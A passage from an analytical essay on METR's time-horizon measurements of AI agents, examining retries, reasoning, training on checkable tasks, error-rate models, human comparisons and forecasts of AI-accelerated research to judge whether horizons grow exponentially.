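METR's repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how much retrying helps a real agent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even with a perfect checker, six attempts would have raised its success rate only from about 50% to 67%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 98%. On METR's average success curve, going from 50% to 67% corresponds to slightly more than one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, spending on attempts would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce a seven-month doubling time, and 77-fold to produce a 131-day doubling time. Both figures are optimistic, because real agents rarely have a perfect checker and later attempts add less than early ones.

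Longer reasoning is a much better use of computation than blind repetition, as the results of DeepSeek's R1 on Sinha and colleagues' addition task showed. But R1 had also had additional training, so its lead over DeepSeek-V3 could come from the longer reasoning, the training, or both. Longer reasoning also can't explain the whole trend, because horizons were already growing exponentially before developers trained reasoning models on a large scale. It more plausibly explains part of the faster growth since 2024.

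Better software around the model seems to have contributed little to the measured trend. METR's switch to new evaluation software for its January 2026 update explained only a small share of the changes in individual horizons. Software that corrects intermediate results, as Zhao did in the arithmetic experiments, could still matter on real projects.

Both kinds of spending fit the chain argument, since catching more mistakes before they become fatal lowers ε. The dispute is over whether ε falls mainly because of training or because of spending. If training is the main reason, a new model should do better than an old one on the same budget. If spending is, the old model should do nearly as well when given the new model's larger budget.

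### Training on work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and METR's tasks all have automatic scoring. Models may therefore have improved faster on this type of task than in other abilities. This could have happened without developers trying to influence METR's results, because they want to sell coding agents and coding provides plentiful automatic rewards.

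Deliberate targeting would be easy, though. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) observed that METR's horizons at the time depended heavily on 14 tasks of one to four hours, and that METR had published descriptions of HCAST tasks with their estimated times. Many of the tasks in that range involved cybersecurity, so training on cybersecurity contests would raise a model's horizon. A developer could generate similar problems or pay a data company to write them. This shows that training in a few areas could affect the curve, but not that any company has deliberately done so.

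Comparisons between developers show some specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues predicted from its overall ability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

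Specialization probably isn't the main cause of the trend. If horizons had grown mostly through narrow practice on software tasks, scores on unrelated tests should predict them poorly. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require no long sequence of actions, explained 75% of the variation in log horizons. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median share explained was 62%. Any two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated, however, so a stronger test would compare models released at the same time.

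METR's comparison of domains suggests how much the growth rate might depend on the type of task. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on a mathematics competition, which is very easy to check, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. All the domains were still improving. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen were about two years behind models on more intellectual tasks, but their horizons doubled at a similar pace. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a narrow weakness can keep horizons short without stopping their growth.

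In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues directly tested AI models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a large gap between fields, but because they come from a single date, they don't show whether the gap is constant or growing.

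Training on checkable tasks could be what makes step errors fall, as the coverage account suggests. But if the error rate falls by a constant factor only where a program can supply rewards, the derivation may be correct for METR's tasks and still be of little use for predicting progress on other work, such as managing a project or choosing a research question.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

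In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on the same task agree far more often than they would if slips were independent. With a fixed threshold, they would always agree, so the data are closer to the threshold prediction but leave room for slips.

The agreement also counts against the simplest ability-threshold account. Nguyen and Fithian found that one number for an agent's ability and one for a task's difficulty did not fully describe how agent and task interact, so they had to allow for extra agreement between runs of the same agent on the same task. Two agents of equal ability can therefore succeed and fail at different tasks of equal difficulty, as they would if each had learned a different set of subtasks.

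Splitting tasks would test the chain more directly. Researchers could divide a two-hour task at its midpoint and measure how often the agent completes each half, giving it a correct first half before it attempts the second. If slips cause the failures and the agent completes each half 70% of the time, it should complete the whole task 49% of the time. If one half contains an obstacle that the agent can't get past, it should fail that half every time and complete the other. Researchers would have to compare the results task by task, because both patterns can give the same average over many tasks.

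Zhao's arithmetic experiments come closest to this test. Neither independent errors at a fixed rate nor a fixed threshold for each half would produce the large shortfall on the full task, so the task's length must have made the steps harder. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for agents on realistic software tasks.

Researchers could measure the role of spending by running successive generations of models with the same limit on computation per task. If spending were the main cause of the growth, horizons would then grow much more slowly than in METR's headline figures. A dollar limit would not be enough, because the same money buys more computation each year. A token limit would be better, though larger models use more computation per token. METR's headline series holds none of these fixed, so the share of growth that comes from spending is still unknown.

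The best evidence on whether training on checkable tasks contributes to the exponential would be a series of time horizons on work that people have to judge. Mertens and colleagues came closest by having experienced workers rate answers to office tasks. The odds of failure fell much more slowly on those tasks than on METR's, as we would expect if automatic checking were responsible for much of the recent speed. But each office task required only a single written answer, so the format could also explain the slower improvement. Repeating METR's judgement tasks with each new generation of models, using tools and tasks of several lengths, would separate the two explanations.

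## When would horizons grow faster or slower than exponentially?

Horizons grow exponentially only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. They grow faster than exponentially if the halvings speed up, grow more slowly if the halvings slow down, and level off if the halvings stop. Under the constant-hazard model, the 50% horizon is 0.693/λ, where λ is the hazard rate, so any assumed path for λ determines the path of the horizon.

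### Other paths for the error rate

Suppose the next halving of the hazard rate takes D months, and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The total time for n halvings is

T = D(1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

Each halving doubles the horizon, so solving for n gives the horizon after T months:

h = h₀ × [1 − (1 − d)T/D]^(ln 2 / ln d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start. If d is above 1, each halving is slower than the last. The part in brackets then rises in a straight line, and the horizon grows as a fixed power of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. If d is below 1, the halvings get quicker, and infinitely many of them fit into D/(1 − d) months. The error rate reaches zero at the end of that time, and the horizon has no limit. Exponential growth is the borderline case in which d is exactly 1.

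The error rate may also have a floor, a part of the hazard that better models never remove. The horizon then can't exceed 0.693 divided by the floor, so a floor of 0.01% per minute caps it at about 116 hours. If the rest of the hazard keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon follows a logistic curve over time. It grows almost exponentially while it is far below the cap, then levels off as it gets close.

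The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of the best current models, and a first halving time of four months, slightly longer than METR's latest estimate. In the second row, only the part of the hazard above the floor halves.

| Path of the hazard rate | Horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 4 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 20,480 hours | Exponential growth |
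| Falls towards a floor of 0.01% per minute | 94 hours | 112 hours | 115 hours | Levels off at 116 hours |
| Each halving takes 10% longer | 270 hours | 1,220 hours | 4,260 hours | Polynomial growth |
| Each halving takes 10% less time | 418 hours | 16,600 hours | 150 million hours | No limit after 40 months |

After a year, the three paths without a floor are still within a factor of 1.6 of each other, which is much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single recent model. Two years later, the longest of the three horizons is about 35,000 times the shortest.

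A floor on the failure rate caps the horizon only if the risk recurs with every further minute of work. If 5% of the tasks in a test are broken, even a perfect agent fails them, so no agent has a 99% horizon. But the 50% horizon is only 7% shorter than it would otherwise be, and it grows just as fast. A recurring floor would be hard to see in advance. Krajewski and colleagues found little sign of one in their benchmark fits, but a floor of 0.01% per minute would add only 0.05 percentage points of failure to a five-minute question.

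At the other extreme, the error rate would be zero if the agent repaired every mistake it made, because only unrepaired mistakes count. That is easier to imagine than an agent that never makes mistakes, but it would still be very hard to achieve.

### Whether growth must eventually be superexponential

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), that growth must at some point become superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The group expects that some AI system will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. If that system can do anything a person can at least half the time, its 50% horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons must start growing faster than exponentially before such a system arrives.

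This argument partly assumes its conclusion. If AI can reach that level only through superexponential growth, someone who doubts such growth can just as well conclude that AI won't reach it by its present route. An AI far more capable than people also doesn't need an infinite horizon. Its horizon might be a thousand years or a million, which steady doubling would reach soon. If an agent's horizon started at 40 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, in under four years and a million working years in about eight and a half.

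A second argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that each tenfold increase in task length may require less new ability than the last. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may require a lot, such as planning and keeping track of earlier decisions. Going from one week to ten weeks may require much less, because someone who can manage a week's project already has most of the skills a longer one needs. Employers seem to rely on this when they use a week-long trial to choose people for jobs that last years.

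The chain argument implies the opposite. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of its one-week tasks completes only one in a thousand ten-week tasks, however few new skills they require. A person with the same 50% horizon would complete about 20% of them, based on the Weibull shape of 0.37 that Hamilton fitted to METR's human data. The argument from skills therefore holds only if agents' success curves become flatter, like people's, but Ord saw little change in the shape of agents' curves as models improved.

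Work trials are also worse evidence about AI than about people, because AI systems can already pass many trials for jobs they can't do. METR's day-long tasks resemble a trial more than an ordinary day at work, so an agent with a one-week horizon on such tasks may be far from able to do a real week of work. If superexponential growth begins when agents can do real week-long projects, their measured horizon might be several months by then. This growth could also begin earlier in some places than in others. AI companies may be among the first, because their projects seldom last more than a year and may be easy to divide into shorter pieces.

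### Insight or many steps

Whether an infinite horizon is possible depends on why long tasks are hard. Solving a problem is a bit like searching a tree of possible moves. A chess game has 20 legal first moves, but a strong player seriously considers only a few. This skill removes bad branches from the search and reveals good ones that a weaker player would overlook. If agents fail long tasks because they overlook the right branch, then enough insight would let them do every task that people can do, and the horizon could become infinite.

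A tree can also be deep, as when writing a video game with a hundred levels takes no more insight than writing one with two. The longer task may still give an agent many more chances to make a mistake. If every step retains some chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the probability of success tends to zero as the task gets longer, so the horizon is finite at every success rate, even for an agent that is better than any person at each step.

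METR's longer tasks require both more steps and more understanding, as when making a trading program thirty times faster is compared with picking out a shell script from four files. If lack of insight is the main limit now, horizons could grow superexponentially until slips become the main limit, and then only as fast as the slip rate allows. Repeated runs suggest that both limits matter. GPT-5 never solved some tasks, which looks like missing insight, and solved others only sometimes, which looks like slips.

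The argument from slips also depends on how strictly the task is scored. Suppose an agent gets each level of the game right 90% of the time. It gets all 100 levels right about once in 40,000 attempts. But if 80 working levels are enough to pass, it passes more than 99% of the time, and a longer game with the same pass mark makes success even more likely. Premise 2, that every step must succeed, is false for this kind of work, so a small error rate doesn't limit how long a task the agent can complete.

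### Comparing agents with people

METR's horizons use the same success rate for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. According to the curve fitted to METR's human data, people have about a 22% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task and a 3% chance at a month-long one. It is therefore odd to require a 50% success rate on month-long tasks before calling an agent as good as a person. An alternative measure is the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as METR's human testers.

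On METR's logistic curves, the odds of success are (h/t)^β for an agent with horizon h and slope β. Writing k and b for the human horizon and slope, the two curves cross at the task length H where (h/H)^β = (k/H)^b. Taking logarithms gives

ln H = (β ln h − b ln k) / (β − b)

In the data behind this comparison, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, while humans had a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56. GPT-5 is more reliable on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, where the curves cross. Beyond that, people are more reliable because their curve falls less steeply.

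Under the formula, the horizon H can become infinite on a finite date even if the error rate is above zero. The denominator is the difference between the slopes of the agent and human curves, so H grows without limit as the agent's curve becomes as flat as the human one, provided the agent's 50% horizon is already longer than the human's. In METR's data up to late 2025, H doubled every 1.9 months. Extrapolating H as a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, put agents ahead of METR's testers at every task length by about the middle or autumn of 2026.

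Claude Opus 4.5 then seemed to confirm this earlier than predicted. Its slope was about 0.58, almost the same as the human slope, and its H was 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years), compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before. We can infer little from this H about what Opus 4.5 can do, because the chance of success at such lengths is near zero on both curves.

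The comparison is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's H falls to 36 minutes. That is quite plausible, since METR thinks its testers had weak incentives. The slopes also predate METR's correction of March 2026, which made agents' curves steeper. With the stronger human curve, the hyperbola still reaches infinity around the end of 2026, but this result depends on extrapolating both curves far beyond the tasks anyone attempted. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a 50% horizon of a month as the mark of human ability, but it doesn't show that agents' error rates are falling faster than exponentially.

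### AI help with AI research

AI systems could shorten the halving time of error rates by doing some of the research that lowers them. In the scaling account, the halving time is inversely proportional to how fast the logarithm of effective compute grows. If AI help makes that logarithm grow 1.7 times as fast, a halving time of 6.8 months falls to 4 months. A constant speed-up like this makes horizons grow faster, but still exponentially. Growth becomes superexponential if the speed-up keeps increasing as agents improve.

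The AI Futures Project's model represents AI's contribution to AI research as a loop. Researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, which determines how much of the research AI can do. The original version started from METR's trend and adjusted it for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI help with research, and for any inherent superexponential growth. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

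Inherent superexponential growth is modelled with a version of the ratio d in which each doubling of the horizon is measured in effective compute instead of months. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this ratio can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, calculated in December 2025 that assuming purely exponential growth would delay his forecast by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, even the exponential version gave 2030.

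The horizon that an Automated Coder needs is also a guess, but it matters less. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that cut moves the Automated Coder's forecast arrival only about six months earlier.

These difficulties led the group to rely less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assumed that uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder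 around May 2028. Extrapolating revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, though the forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen their inputs to suit their existing views.

AI then turned out to contribute more to research than the model had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

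Even if AI greatly speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating, because new ideas get harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 version of the model, AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run was not enough by itself to sustain acceleration. Once AI did all the research, each doubling of its contribution to research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. The group had overlooked these diminishing returns in its earlier AI 2027 model, which treated a lasting twofold speed-up in research as a lasting twofold speed-up in progress.

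According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is some evidence against such limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the most severe bottlenecks. But he thinks that a shortage of compute for experiments could become a constraint later, and that some algorithms may work only at larger training scales. He also attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

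Horizons could grow superexponentially because longer tasks get inherently easier to add, or because AI speeds up research. These would look the same on a graph of horizons against time, but not on a log-log graph of horizons against effective compute. There, the line would bend upwards if longer tasks get easier to add, but would stay straight if AI is only speeding up research, with models moving along it faster. The comparison by Whitfill and colleagues is the closest to such a graph, and its lines flattened slightly at the top. But it covers only older models with short horizons, too early to show the upward bend that the theory predicts.

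### Testing the shape of the trend

METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. Horizons would grow in a straight line if the error rate were inversely proportional to time, and would follow the simplest hyperbola if the error rate fell by the same amount every year until it reached zero. METR's test therefore counts against both of these paths for the error rate, at least up to early 2025.

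Milder departures from exponential growth are still possible. With only about a dozen leading models, METR's researchers chose not to fit more flexible curves, such as one in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. Such a curve includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and there were too few data to show whether a better fit reflected a real departure from exponential growth.

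METR rejected a logistic trend because it saw no sign of a slowdown in the data, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling grows only 10% more slowly than the exponential it started as. If the ceiling were 400 hours, today's best models would be at about that point, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4.0 months, well inside Kinniment and colleagues' latest interval. A hazard floor low enough to allow 400-hour tasks could therefore already be slowing growth without anyone being able to detect it.

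Later analyses have not settled whether horizons grow exponentially. Moss found that four curve shapes, including an exponential, fit METR's data equally well. Another comparison, of AI models from GPT-3.5 onwards, used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. It favoured an exponential for METR's 50% horizon and a hyperbola for the human-relative horizon, but the result changed easily depending on which AI models were included.

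The faster growth since 2024 can be read in two ways, which lead to very different forecasts. Doubling times have fallen from 7.3 months before GPT-4 to 3.6 months, over roughly ten doublings. If each doubling has been shorter than the last by the same proportion, d is about 0.93, and the horizon becomes infinite in four to five years. If growth changed pace once, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, d is 1 before and after the change, and the horizon stays finite. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second reading in December 2025, partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where he had no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. He still thought the faster growth might be the start of a climb to an infinite horizon.

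Two more years of good measurements would distinguish between most of the paths in the table, but those measurements may be hard to get. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs more, and the cost rises about as fast as the horizon. The AI Futures Project warned that METR might have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when the difference between steady growth and growth that reaches infinity should become visible.
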